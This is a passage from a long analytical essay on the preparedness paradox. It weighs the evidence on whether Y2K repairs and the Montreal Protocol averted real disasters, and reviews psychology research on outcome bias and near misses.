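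The university then asked its more than 150 departments, institutes and colleges to list and check their systems. These institutions included laboratories with particle accelerators, medical departments that treated patients, an aerial photography unit and colleges that operate much like hotels. Most systems were fine, and most of the faulty ones were personal computers whose date somebody would have to set by hand in January. The university replaced some radiation counters, two door-entry systems and three burglar alarms, but Anderson found that staff could have worked around all of these failures. If an electronic lock fails, for instance, a locksmith can fit an ordinary one in half an hour.

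Anderson concluded that none of the bugs would have seriously affected the university's work even if everyone had ignored them until January. He thought small-business owners who were doing nothing were acting quite rationally.

Anderson's survey is some of the best evidence on the sceptical side, because what he found changed his mind and he said so before the outcome was known. However, manufacturers had already supplied fixes for all the university's major equipment with date faults, such as its NMR scanners. Anderson therefore showed that the university's own search achieved little once the suppliers had done their part, but not what would have happened if the suppliers had also done nothing. He also still worried about big companies with large central systems, and said it would not surprise him if a well-known one collapsed.

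### Was Italy an untreated comparison?

The reply to Quiggin is that Italy and the other late starters had protection they did not pay for. Thomas, who makes this argument, ran the consulting firm Deloitte's international Y2K services for several years, so he has a professional stake in it. When a manufacturer corrected a product for its American customers, its Italian customers could get the correction too. Late starters could also buy the new automatic tools. The Senate committee added that multinational companies had repaired their foreign branches, and that countries short of time had put extra staff on duty and switched to manual operation. All this spillover would weaken Quiggin's comparison between late starters and countries that prepared earlier.

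The Cooperation Center describes another benefit to late starters. When the early starters began, nobody knew which devices in power plants or telephone exchanges might have a fault. Their testing showed that serious risks were confined to a small number of situations, so late starters saved a great deal of work by checking only those. This benefit is less helpful to the Center's case, because the testing also showed that most equipment had never been in danger.

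Quiggin had considered the spillover argument and rejected it. He says that if safety depended on checking huge numbers of individual devices, Italy could not have relied on American results, and that if it could rely on them, Australia could have done the same. His first point is too strong, because a mass-produced controller has the same fault in Italy as in America. It holds better for software that an Italian bank had written for itself, which somebody in Italy had to repair. His second point is a good argument against Australia's policy, but not every country could have waited, since the tools existed only because some had started early. In 1996, experts also expected repairs to become more expensive for anyone who waited.

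Italy can't serve as an example of a country that did nothing about Y2K, because by one estimate it spent half as much as the United States for its size. Thomas quotes the Cooperation Center's spending estimates, which came from the research firm IDC and covered 50 countries. In 1999 the United States spent $34 billion, Italy $2.5 billion and Venezuela $100 million. Nobody had reliable counts of computers in each country, so the Center divided these sums by the number of telephone lines. This gives about $195 per line in the United States, $97 in Italy and $38 in Venezuela.

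But half is probably too high. The index seems to cover only 1999, and the Americans had already been working for years by then. The Senate committee quotes an estimate, also from IDC, that the United States spent $134 billion in all. If the two figures are comparable, total American spending was about $780 per line, eight times Italy's figure for 1999. Italy's total must be somewhat higher than its 1999 spending, but probably not by much, because its national effort started so late.

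But spending is a poor measure of how much code was repaired, because the price of repairs was falling so fast. At a few cents a line, a dollar in 1999 could correct perhaps twenty times as much code as a dollar in 1996. Italy might have spent an eighth as much per telephone line as the United States and still have repaired a similar share of its important software, though nobody appears to have counted how much either country repaired.

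The totals are also uncertain. The Senate committee lists estimates from $100 billion to $225 billion for the United States alone. It attributes the lowest to the Commerce Department, and the often-quoted worldwide figure of $500 billion to a Newsweek journalist. The committee also quotes the U.S. Department of Commerce (1999), which assessed Y2K's economic effects six weeks before the date and concluded that some of the spending merely brought forward purchases of new hardware and software.

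Italians may not have been as unaware as Quiggin suggests, either. In an Ipsos survey published that December (Ipsos, 1999), 10% of Italians with an opinion expected serious and widespread disruption, and another 32% expected some economic damage. The American figures were 2% and 35%. These percentages leave out people who had never heard of the bug or were unsure about it, and they don't measure how much repair work was done. Still, the survey makes it doubtful that 85% of Italians were unaware of the bug by the end of the year.

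The Senate committee listed several failures in Italy: court computers failed in Naples and Venice, the Bari court's data for 1999 was accidentally erased, 20 small-town governments had problems, and Telecom Italia had signalling and billing errors. Italy started late, spent less and had minor trouble, which counts against the claim that only an early and exhaustive programme could have prevented disaster. But we can learn little from it about what would have happened with no repairs at all.

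Bulgaria comes closer to a comparison case without preparation. It ranked last on the Cooperation Center's spending index, at $2 per telephone line, while Sweden ranked first at $318. (The Center argued that the true differences in spending were much smaller, but a range of 159 to one is still very wide.) The only Bulgarian failure on the Senate committee's list is that some internet servers were unavailable shortly after midnight. The Center argued that countries like Bulgaria had few problems because they depended less on computers. Quiggin objects that the computers poorer countries did have would have been older and run older programs, so they should have been the worst affected. Both arguments are plausible, and neither side had data on how much of Bulgaria's economy ran on software that used dates.

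### Which systems were in danger?

Most of the sceptics' evidence is about personal computers, laboratory instruments, door locks and factory controllers. For these, the warnings were badly exaggerated. Kraft's tests, Anderson's survey, the collapse of the forecasts for embedded chips and the experience of small firms all support this. The Senate committee's list includes surveys in which about 5% of British private firms had computer failures, and a report of malfunctions at more than 15% of small businesses in France, but these firms coped with the faults.

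The defenders have a stronger case when it comes to the large programs that banks, insurers, tax offices and big employers had written or adapted for themselves. These programs use dates in almost every calculation, and no outside supplier could send a correction for them. Anderson recalls an example from 1986, when he worked for a British bank that was installing new accounting software. His boss noticed that it stored years as two digits and worked out that 180-day deposits would go wrong 180 days before the millennium, followed by 90-day deposits and finally current accounts. Senior managers refused to reconsider, the boss resigned, and the bank later spent a fortune fixing the software.

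Neither Quiggin nor Anderson names a large bank or insurer that left such software alone and came through unharmed. In Computerworld's *Did IS Spend Too Much on Y2K Bug Fix?*, the vice president for information technology at Amerisure, an American insurer, says there was no question that the programs his staff examined would have failed, though he was defending his own budget. A small failure did occur in December 1999, when card terminals that HSBC supplied to British shops began to reject valid cards. The terminals looked four working days ahead, so they reached dates in 2000 before the year began. Retailers put their lost sales at $5 million.

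Quiggin exempts a few "mission-critical" systems from fix on failure, so the disagreement is about how many systems belonged in that group. In Anderson's experience, a substantial change to a bank's software can take years. If many large organisations had needed such changes in January 2000, they would have competed for the same few programmers. Fix on failure also depends on people noticing the failure. PathLAN kept printing results, and the first sign of trouble was the birth of babies whose mothers had been falsely reassured.

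The most frightening predictions, such as long power cuts and the breakdown of telephone networks, have the least support. The Cooperation Center says that even at the end of 1999 there was no consensus on how likely these were. It later found that a Y2K "failure" in an electricity or telephone system often meant that managers received incorrect information while the service continued. Thomas accepts that systems depended on one another less tightly than engineers had feared. He also lists exaggeration among his reasons for the mild outcome, and blames it on headline writers, religious sects, and consultants and suppliers with something to sell. But he adds that some exaggeration was necessary to get people's attention.

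Most likely, the repairs averted serious and expensive disruption to payments, billing and records, and the warnings of a general breakdown were largely a false alarm. How much of the money was wasted remains unknown.

The Senate committee instead defended the spending by arguing that the evidence available in 1998 and early 1999 made inaction too risky. That could be true even if the alarm was false, just as it was right to run from a tsunami that never came. The argument is weaker for money spent on embedded systems after tests had begun to show how few were faulty.

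### How people came to remember it

The US Senate committee subtitled its final report "Crisis Averted" and disbanded on the day it came out, 29 February 2000. According to Deseret News, its chairman, Robert Bennett, said that the problems could have been catastrophic without the work of his committee, business and government, and that the spending had been "very much worth it". The committee had held 35 hearings to press people into making repairs, so it was partly judging its own work. It also admitted that the full extent of the failures would probably never be known, because companies and countries had no reason to report them. Australia, Britain, Germany and 29 other countries had reported no incidents to the Cooperation Center's website, although reliable news services had found many in those countries.

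Public opinion is harder to follow because pollsters asked different questions over time. Gallup (1999) tracked what Americans expected to happen. *Public Skepticism About Extent of Y2K Computer Problems Proves Accurate* reports a Gallup poll taken three days before the New Year, in which respondents also gave their opinion of the warnings. Quiggin cites a 2000 survey by the publisher CMP Media, and in 2024 YouGov asked Americans to look back on Y2K.

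| Date | Who answered | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9–13 December 1998 | US adults (Gallup) | Will Y2K computer mistakes cause major problems, minor problems or none? | 34% major, 51% minor, 10% none |
| 18–21 November 1999 | 1,010 US adults (Gallup) | The same | 12% major, 71% minor, 14% none |
| 28 December 1999 | 622 US adults (Gallup) | Are the warnings in the news necessary precautions or unnecessary overreactions? | 59% necessary, 38% unnecessary |
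| 2000 | 1,750 IT professionals and consumers (CMP Media) | Was Y2K mostly hype? (wording not given) | 63% yes |
| 11–28 January 2024 | US citizens aged 30 and over, from a sample of 1,000 adults (YouGov) | Was it an exaggerated problem that wasted time and resources, or a serious problem which was effectively managed? | 68% exaggerated, 14% managed, 18% unsure |

The polls don't show that belief in the threat fell from 59% of Americans before the date to 14% now. Gallup asked about the warnings, and a person can think a warning necessary without thinking the danger large. Each of YouGov's two options combined an opinion about the danger with an opinion about the response, so neither fit somebody who believed that the bug was serious and that companies had also wasted a lot of money. YouGov also drew its respondents from a panel of volunteers, and some of them had been five years old in 1999.

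The wording of poll questions made a large difference to the results, even within a few weeks. In November 1999, 12% of Americans told Gallup that Y2K would cause major problems. On 28 December, Gallup asked how likely major problems were, and 37% said "very" or "somewhat" likely. The higher figure does not indicate a sudden panic, since Gallup's *American Concern About Y2K Continues to Drop* (1999) reported in mid-December that concern was still falling.

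The polls show that most Americans had stopped expecting a disaster well before the date. The share who expected major problems fell by about two-thirds in 1999, while the share who had heard "a great deal" about the bug rose from 39% to 70%. A natural reading is that people heard about the repairs and trusted them, in which case a quiet New Year should not have surprised them or changed their opinion of the original danger. Before the outcome was known, 38% already called the warnings an overreaction. If the CMP Media figure is sound, a majority of those surveyed called the scare hype within a year. The preparedness paradox may have added to the number of sceptics, but without the same question asked before and after the date, we cannot tell by how much.

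Americans may also remember more concern about Y2K than there was. In a 2024 YouGov poll, 72% of respondents remembered most other people being very or somewhat concerned, but only 32% remembered being concerned themselves. Those who remembered others as very concerned were also especially likely to say that there had been too much concern. If Americans now remember more fear than Gallup found in late 1999, the quiet outcome will make the warnings seem more exaggerated than it did at the time.

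Judged against the technical evidence, the 68% are right about the embedded chips and the predictions of a general breakdown, but probably wrong if they mean that banks and insurers could have left their programs alone.

Thomas says that people often cite Y2K as an example of an exaggerated threat, or as a reason to ignore experts on dangers such as climate change, and he thinks this is completely the wrong lesson. He doesn't name anyone who has argued this way, or any policy that a government dropped or weakened as a result. He does suggest a practical effect in his own profession, where he says engineers went on building software much as before, "perhaps because Y2K remediation was so successful" and industries reorganise only after a catastrophe. That would be a clear case of successful prevention weakening later protection, but he offers it as a guess, and commercial pressure to release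 software quickly would also explain the behaviour.

The closing of the Y2K offices is weak evidence that support was lost. Quiggin notes that governments had planned to run some programmes for years but ended them within months. But the date had passed, and the Senate committee disbanded because its charter required it to. While closing his committee, Bennett urged President Clinton to keep the White House's Y2K centre open as a defence against hackers. Quiggin looked at 160 news stories from October 2003 that mentioned Y2K, and found that more than 100 referred either to an unfounded scare or to the boom in equipment sales and the slump that followed. A smaller number credited the preparations with serving as a rehearsal for emergencies such as the attacks of 11 September 2001.

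The people who had raised the alarm seem to have faced few consequences. Some company executives questioned the bills, as Computerworld reported, but IT managers mainly received praise. Quiggin, who wanted more of a reckoning, found no lawsuits or inquiries to assign blame for overspending. Most people in YouGov's poll said the effort had wasted time and resources, but more approved than disapproved of how companies and the government had handled it.

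## What did the ozone treaty avert, and why has it lasted?

The Y2K repairs had an end date, but the ozone layer will need protection for most of a century. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out ozone-destroying chemicals, has therefore had to last longer than the alarm that led to it. No country was unaffected by the treaty and could serve as a comparison, so the claim that it averted a disaster depends on chemistry, measurements and simulations.

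### How chlorofluorocarbons destroy ozone

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule instead of two. Most of it is in the stratosphere, where it absorbs ultraviolet light that damages DNA and causes skin cancer. Scientists measure ozone in Dobson units. According to NOAA (2026), the US agency that monitors the atmosphere, 100 units would form a layer one millimetre thick at surface pressure. A normal amount overhead is around 300 units, which would form a layer only three millimetres thick.

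Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are synthetic gases that manufacturers had put in refrigerators and spray cans since the 1930s. They seemed ideal because they react with almost nothing. In 1974 two chemists at the University of California, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, argued that this was the problem. Since nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down, they drift up into the stratosphere, where strong ultraviolet light splits them and frees chlorine atoms. Two reactions then follow:

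Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, then gives it up in a second reaction. The chlorine atom can then react with more ozone, so a single one can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

CFCs also last a long time. About 2% of the CFC-11, one of the most common types, in the air breaks down each year. If factories kept releasing the same amount every year, the quantity in the air would rise until it reached about 50 times a year's emissions. It was far below that level in the 1980s, so freezing production would not have stopped the build-up.

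In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that CFCs would eventually destroy about 16% of the ozone layer, but by 1984 it had cut the estimate to between 2% and 4%. Anyone judging the warning then could reasonably have called it exaggerated.

In 1985, the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over its Halley station was thinning sharply every spring. Satellites showed that the thinning covered the whole continent. The year's lowest satellite reading fell from 194 units in 1979 to 124 in 1985 and 73 in 1994, according to NASA's *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum*. The "hole" is the area where ozone falls below 220 units, a level never recorded before 1979.

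No model had predicted the Antarctic ozone hole, because the models left out reactions on the surface of cloud particles. Most chlorine in the stratosphere is normally held in compounds that don't harm ozone. In the Antarctic winter, a ring of wind called the polar vortex traps air so cold that clouds form in the stratosphere. Reactions on the cloud particles release chlorine from those compounds, and when sunlight returns in spring, the chlorine destroys most of the ozone at the height of the clouds within weeks.

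Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, before scientists had settled the cause of the hole. Some still thought air currents might explain it. That month, instruments on a NASA research aircraft flying into the hole from Chile found that chlorine monoxide, the ClO in the reactions above, rose steeply just where ozone fell.

The original treaty was fairly weak. It required industrial countries to halve their use of five CFCs by the end of the 1990s, and atmospheric chlorine would have kept rising even if everyone had complied. Most of the reduction came from later agreements. In London in 1990, governments agreed to end CFC production and set up a fund for poorer countries, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they brought the deadline for rich countries forward to 1996. They later added rules on the first substitutes, HCFCs, which damage ozone less than CFCs do. The Kigali Amendment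 of 2016 covers the next generation, HFCs, which don't harm ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases.

### Simulating a world without the treaty

The best-known world-avoided model, published in 2009 by Paul Newman of NASA and his colleagues, simulated an atmosphere in which nobody regulated ozone-depleting chemicals and production grew by 3% a year. The simulated world had lost 17% of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065. The polar holes lasted all year. In the 2050s the air high above the tropics became cold enough for the kind of ozone destruction seen over Antarctica to begin there, and ozone in that layer fell almost to zero within about five years. By 2060 the ultraviolet light that causes sunburn had more than doubled in summer at northern mid-latitudes, where most Europeans and North Americans live.

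Paul Young and his colleagues added plants to the picture in 2021. CFCs are themselves greenhouse gases, and the team put the warming from that effect alone at about 1.7°C by the end of the century. They then estimated how much the extra ultraviolet light would stunt plants, which would take up less carbon dioxide. Plants and soils would have held 325 to 690 billion tonnes less carbon, which might have added another 0.5°C to 1°C of warming. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, seems to have had this result in mind when he credited the treaty with preventing "up to an extra 1 degree C" of warming by protecting plants, in a remark reported by Braun (2023), in *Ozone layer recovers, limiting global warming by 0.5 Celsius*. (The half a degree in Braun's title is a separate estimate, for the Kigali Amendment's limits on HFCs.)

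Some of the assumptions behind these numbers are much easier to check than others. Researchers can measure the reactions in a laboratory. They can also give a model the actual emissions and see whether it reproduces the ozone that instruments have recorded, a comparison that Steinbrecht (2026), in *State of the Climate in 2025*, makes for several regions and heights. A match gives some reason to trust the model at chlorine levels near those the Earth has seen. The simulated tropical collapse of the 2050s happens at far higher levels, for which there are no observations.

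The assumed growth rate matters most and can't be checked. At 3% a year, production would grow tenfold in the 78 years from the treaty's signing to 2065. At 1% it would only double, and the worst results would presumably arrive much later, if at all. Three per cent was modest compared with growth before 1974, but sales of the main CFCs fell for several years after Molina and Rowland's warning, as Americans gave up aerosol sprays and the US government then banned most of them. Once the hole appeared, some countries would surely have restricted CFCs without a treaty. Newman's simulation therefore describes what would have happened if nobody had acted, and the treaty accounts for only part of the difference between that outcome and the real one.

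Young's estimate also depends on an assumption about how badly ultraviolet light stunts plants. The team used a range of values because experiments disagree, and most of them tested much smaller increases in ultraviolet light than the model produces. The plant result is therefore the least certain of the set. Predictions of skin cancer are similarly uncertain, because people might have stayed out of stronger sun.

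A shorter simulation is more convincing because it covers only a quarter of a century of extra emissions, so the assumed growth rate has less effect on the result. In 2015, Martyn Chipperfield and his colleagues used actual weather records to simulate what would have happened by 2013 without the treaty. They found that the Antarctic hole would have been 40% larger, and that the Arctic would have had a deep hole of its own in the unusually cold spring of 2011.

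The evidence that the treaty averted a threat is about as good as such evidence gets. Scientists understand the mechanism, they observed it in the atmosphere, and the damage had begun before anyone acted. The sceptic's strongest objection is that nobody can know to within a factor of two how large the disaster would have been in the second half of this century.

### How far the ozone layer has recovered

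The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the UN Environment Programme publish a scientific assessment of the ozone layer every four years. According to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, the 2022 edition projected that, if countries kept to their policies, ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The executive summary of the next edition is out, and the full report is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

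The last two Antarctic seasons show how misleading a single year's measurements can be. IT-Online's *2025 ozone hole ranks as 5th-smallest since 1992* (2025) gives the American measurements for the first season, and NOAA gives those for the second.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average area, 7 September to 13 October | 18.7 million km² | 25 million km² |
| Largest area on one day | 22.9 million km² (9 September) | 27.1 million km² (18 September) |
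| Rank by average area | 14th smallest in 46 years | 7th largest in 48 years |
| Estimated extra area if chemicals were still at their level in 2000 | More than 2.6 million km² | About 3.5 million km² |

Weather changes the size of the ozone hole from year to year, even while the treaty is working. WMO (2026) reported that the greatest shortfall of ozone in 2025 was 36.7 million tonnes, more than a quarter below the average for 1990 to 2010. In 2026 the hole grew to a size that Newman said had not occurred for a decade, because the polar vortex was unusually large and strong and a bigger area was cold enough for the clouds to form. In mid-September of that year, Europe's Copernicus monitoring service found that the hole's area was well above average but its depth was close to normal, according to Down To Earth's *Ozone hole reaches notable threshold early again as area increases above average*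 (2026). Weather can also make the treaty look more effective than it is. The 2019 hole was the smallest since 1982, mostly because of freak conditions high over Antarctica.

The last row of the table is a small world-avoided estimate. It is fairly reliable because it changes only the amount of chemicals and leaves the year's weather as it was. Direct measurements of the chemicals are even more reliable. Chemical levels in the Antarctic stratosphere peaked around 2000 and have since fallen about a third of the way back to where they were before the hole. NASA also describes satellite evidence from 2018 that winter ozone destruction over the Antarctic fell by 20% between 2005 and 2016.

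The ozone layer's recovery may be slowing. In November 2025 American scientists expected the Antarctic hole to recover around the late 2060s, and a year later NASA wrote of recovery in the 2070s. One likely cause is a treaty exemption that lets factories use ozone-depleting chemicals as feedstocks, the raw materials for other chemicals. Negotiators allowed this because they assumed that only 0.5% would escape into the air. Reimann, Western and colleagues challenge that assumption in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (2026). Feedstock emissions, together with debris from spacecraft, could delay recovery by up to a decade, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026).

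### "Nobody ever mentioned the ozone layer again"

On 20 July 2022 the conservative American commentator Matt Walsh asked his Twitter followers whether they remembered being told to panic about the ozone hole. He wrote that "they" had "suddenly just stopped talking about it", and in a second post he said that they had also scared schoolchildren into believing that acid rain was a real and urgent threat. LADbible reported that tens of thousands of people liked, shared or answered the posts. Derek Thompson, a journalist at The Atlantic, replied that scientists had identified the chemicals responsible and countries had acted on the findings.

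Walsh was right that newspapers and schools talk about the ozone hole much less than they did around 1990. But he was wrong to treat that silence as a sign that the danger had been invented, because news coverage would also have faded if governments had dealt with it. Scientists had kept publishing an assessment every few years and measuring the hole every spring, and Newman and his colleagues had spent years working out what would have happened without the treaty. The claim that "it went away by itself" is also false, because the hole is still there.

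Acid rain has a similar history. Coal-burning power stations released sulphur dioxide, which turned to acid in the clouds and damaged lakes and forests. Acid rain still falls, but much less than it used to in Europe and North America, and Adhikari, in a fact-check for Logically Facts, credits strict air-pollution rules. Scientists have better comparisons for acid rain than for ozone, because countries cut their sulphur emissions at different times and researchers could monitor individual lakes.

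It is unclear how many people share Walsh's view, because there seems to be no published poll asking what became of the ozone hole or whether the warnings were exaggerated, as YouGov did for Y2K. The available evidence is anecdotal. For the University of Sheffield's *Debunking the Myth of Environmental "Hoaxes"*, volunteers read online comments about British councils' climate policies and kept finding the Millennium bug, acid rain and the ozone hole cited together as past hoaxes. People who comment on such stories are hardly typical, and many had their own reasons to distrust environmental warnings. But the comments do show that some people cite averted threats to dismiss new ones, which Martyn Thomas could not document for Y2K.

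Any effect on policy is much harder to find. In September 2022, two months after Walsh's posts, the US Senate approved the Kigali Amendment by 69 votes to 27, with 21 Republicans in favour. American manufacturers had lobbied for it because they already made the replacements for HFCs and wanted access to markets abroad.

### Why the treaty outlasted the alarm

That vote suggests the treaty lasted partly because keeping it suited the companies it regulated. Chemical firms had resisted controls in the 1970s and early 1980s, but the few large producers that dominated the market were also best placed to invent and sell replacements. Once they had built new factories and customers had bought new refrigerators, nobody stood to gain much by bringing CFCs back. A protective measure that people must renew every year at a visible cost is much easier to drop.

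The treaty's history offers a partial test of this explanation, because substitutes were better for some chemicals than for others. Methyl bromide, a gas that farmers use to kill pests in soil, was hard to replace. Rich countries were supposed to give it up by 2005, but the United States kept obtaining exemptions for more than a decade afterwards, largely for Californian strawberries. Commitment was weaker for methyl bromide, which had worse alternatives, even though the rules, the scientists and the ozone hole were the same as for CFCs. This is only one chemical, but it supports the explanation.

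There is also good evidence that money helped the treaty last. China and India stayed out at first because they had done little to cause the problem and wanted refrigerators. Both joined within about two years of the London meeting that created the fund. Money also helped in Russia, whose government admitted in the mid-1990s that it could not meet the deadline for phasing out CFCs. Its factories stopped making CFCs in 2000, after foreign donors paid for them to close.

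The effect of the trade rules is harder to assess. The treaty forbids members to trade in the controlled chemicals with countries that have not joined, so a country that stayed out risked losing both its suppliers and its customers. The economist Scott Barrett has argued that this threat was essential to the treaty's success, because it removed the advantage of staying out while others paid. He may well be right, but there is little direct evidence of the threat's effect, because every country has now joined and members hardly ever had to carry it out. Fear of losing trade and hope of funding would also have pushed a country like South Korea in the same direction at the same time, so it is hard to tell which mattered more.

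The ozone hole certainly helped the treaty at the start. A danger that satellites could photograph was easier to explain than a forecast of a few per cent less ozone in a hundred years, and the agreements of 1990 and 1992 came while the hole was growing fast. Its influence on later decisions is doubtful. The Kigali Amendment, the largest extension of the treaty in this century, restricts HFCs, which do no harm to ozone, so concern about the hole can hardly explain it. The Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) nonetheless reports that almost all members have met their first targets, and that world production and use of HFCs fell in 2024 after peaking in 2023.

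The treaty also requires a scientific review at least every four years, a requirement that the designers of an AI pause could copy. After a review, members can tighten the limits on chemicals already covered without asking every parliament to ratify a new agreement, so they can act on the findings even when the press isn't interested. It is difficult to prove that the reviews caused the cuts that followed, but the case of CFC-11 shows what continuous measurement can do.

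Every country was supposed to have stopped making CFC-11 by 2010, and governments had reported almost no production since 2006. Old insulation foam and refrigerators were still leaking the gas, so scientists expected the amount in the air to fall at a predictable, gradually changing rate. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and his colleagues reported that the fall had slowed by about half after 2012. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by around 13,000 tonnes, or 25%, and concluded that somebody was probably making CFC-11 again. The difference in concentration between the hemispheres had also grown, which placed the source in the north, and readings from Hawaii pointed to eastern Asia.

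The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then found Chinese foam manufacturers who admitted using the gas because it was cheaper. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and his colleagues used stations in South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40% to 60% of the increase to eastern China, mainly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The Chinese government increased its inspections and closed illegal factories. Global emissions fell by 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, back to about their level before the lapse.

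Few members of the public would have noticed any of this. The extra gas had too small an effect on the ozone hole to be distinguished from the effect of the weather. Governments' own reports didn't show it either, because the illegal producers were unlikely to declare themselves. Scientists found the lapse by measuring the air, although six years passed between the first rise and the published finding. They were also partly lucky, because monitoring stations happened to be downwind of eastern China. They have never fully located the rest of the increase, and the same factories might have gone on for longer in a region without stations.

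The evidence is strongest for substitutes and funding as reasons why countries complied, and for measurement as a reason why cheating did not last. None of the three relies on voters remembering the 1980s. But this evidence comes from a single treaty in which every favourable condition was present at once, so nobody can test how it would have fared without the fund or with a thousand small producers instead of a few large ones.

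Some of those supports are now weaker. The treaty's technical panel estimated that poorer countries would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion for 2027 to 2029, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda*. In November 2026, members agreed on $695 million, of which only $360 million was new money, the Ozone Secretariat reported. The previous three-year sum was a record $965 million, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). At the same meeting, members failed to agree on new monitoring stations for the regions that lack them. They also discussed HFC-23, a strong greenhouse gas found in the air in larger amounts than countries report, and agreed to ask members to share data voluntarily. Two months earlier, Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports, WMO had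 warned that the world was losing its ability to track the ozone layer's recovery.

The evidence doesn't establish that governments are cutting back because the danger no longer frightens them, as the preparedness paradox would predict. Negotiators were already worried about tight budgets, nearly half of the new package is money the fund had not yet spent, and the talks about stations broke down over practical arrangements with host countries. But the treaty depends on measurement, and if another lapse like the one with CFC-11 began in a region with no stations, the first sign of it could again come years late, with fewer instruments to trace it.

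## Do people and voters discount dangers that did not arrive?

No pollster asked the same question before and after Y2K or the ozone treaty, so neither case shows whether successful prevention changes people's minds. Researchers have come closer to an answer with experiments on how people judge decisions and lucky escapes, and with studies of storm warnings and elections.

### Judging a decision by its result

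Suppose two surgeons with the same information recommend the same operation to two identical patients, and one patient dies. People tend to think worse of the decision that preceded the death. This is outcome bias. *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) accepts that results are sometimes relevant to judging a decision. If a space shuttle explodes and we know nothing else, we can reasonably suspect that somebody decided badly, because the explosion is a clue to what the managers knew. But once we know everything they knew, we learn nothing more about the quality of their decision from the explosion.

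Baron and Hershey therefore gave their participants all the relevant facts. In their first experiment, 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania rated 15 medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man with heart pain has a bypass operation that should extend his life by five years but kills 8% of patients. The students rated one version in which the operation succeeded and another, elsewhere in the list, in which the man died. Across the matched pairs, they rated the decision an average of 0.70 points higher after a success. They gave both versions the same rating in nearly half of the pairs, and many said they had remembered their earlier answer and repeated it.

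Aiyer, Kam and colleagues avoided that problem in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) by showing each of 692 online participants only one version of the heart case.

| Who decided to operate | 1988, success | 1988, failure | 2023, success | 2023, failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 0.85 | −0.05 | 1.81 | 0.45 |
| Patient | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.76 | 0.90 |

The gaps in 2023 equal 1.10 standard deviations for physicians and 0.77 for patients, which is large for a psychology experiment. However, the result comes from a single medical story, and every participant learned an outcome, so we can't tell whether success raises the ratings, failure lowers them, or both. The students whom Baron and Hershey asked thought outcomes should not count. In 2023, only 44 participants agreed, and even they gave higher ratings after a success.

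Outcome bias clearly helps an official who ignores a leaking dam and gets lucky, but it is less obvious that it hurts one who pays for a repair. A dry town is a good outcome, so the bias ought to make residents think well of the repair, unless they think only of the bill and the road closures. Another of Baron and Hershey's results fits the preparedness paradox better. When people judged gambles, they rated a choice more highly if the option not taken turned out badly than if it turned out well. A town that repairs its dam never finds out whether the dam would have failed otherwise, so its engineers miss the credit they would get if residents could see that it would have flooded the town.

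Hindsight bias may also contribute. Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975 that people who know how an event turned out judge that outcome to have been more likely than people who don't know it do. Residents who know that a repaired dam held may come to believe it would have held without the repair. But Fischhoff was not studying prevention, and residents could equally come to believe that the repair was bound to work.

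### Near misses

Most research on near misses concerns people who escaped a disaster by luck. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA staff to rate the manager of a space mission that, depending on the version, succeeded, failed, or survived only by luck. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both well above the manager whose mission failed.

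A lucky escape can also affect the next decision. In another of their experiments, participants operated a simulated Mars rover and chose whether to drive on when a sandstorm was likely. All of them knew that a storm had a 40% chance of wrecking the wheels, and half also learned that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed. Tinsley, Dillon and Peter Madsen reported in Harvard Business Review in 2011 that three-quarters of the group with this history drove on, compared with 13% of the others.

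NASA had made a similar mistake. In January 2003, foam broke off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and damaged its wing. The shuttle broke up on its return, killing all seven astronauts. Foam had hit shuttles on many earlier flights, and because they had all returned, managers had come to see foam strikes as a maintenance problem. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* reports Madsen's finding that NASA recorded and used near misses better when its leaders stressed safety and the importance of the project. Staff were reporting few near misses when Columbia flew.

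The hurricane experiments are closer to the choices ordinary people face. In *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011) tested members of the public alongside specialists in risk and natural disasters. According to Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security*, people in both groups chose less flood insurance if they had experienced a near miss, and some chose none. In a second study, people who had escaped by chance were less willing to evacuate from a hurricane.

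Only some near misses make people careless. Dillon, in *Close encounters*, distinguishes "resilient" near misses, which people take as a sign that they are safe, from "vulnerable" ones, which they take as a sign of how close they came to harm. The same storm can produce either kind. A family whose house survives may conclude that the house is solid. If they also saw a tree crush the car next door, they may think about what would have happened if the tree had fallen the other way.

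In *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, Dillon and Tinsley (2015) compared the two kinds of near miss in an experiment. People who read about an earlier near miss with no damage were less likely to protect themselves than people who read about no near miss or about one with obvious damage. The harmless near miss made participants more optimistic in general but did not change their appetite for risk. Dillon believes that near misses change how dangerous an event feels, through the memories that come to mind, but leave people's estimates of its likelihood much the same. This would explain how the rover drivers could quote the 40% figure and still drive on.

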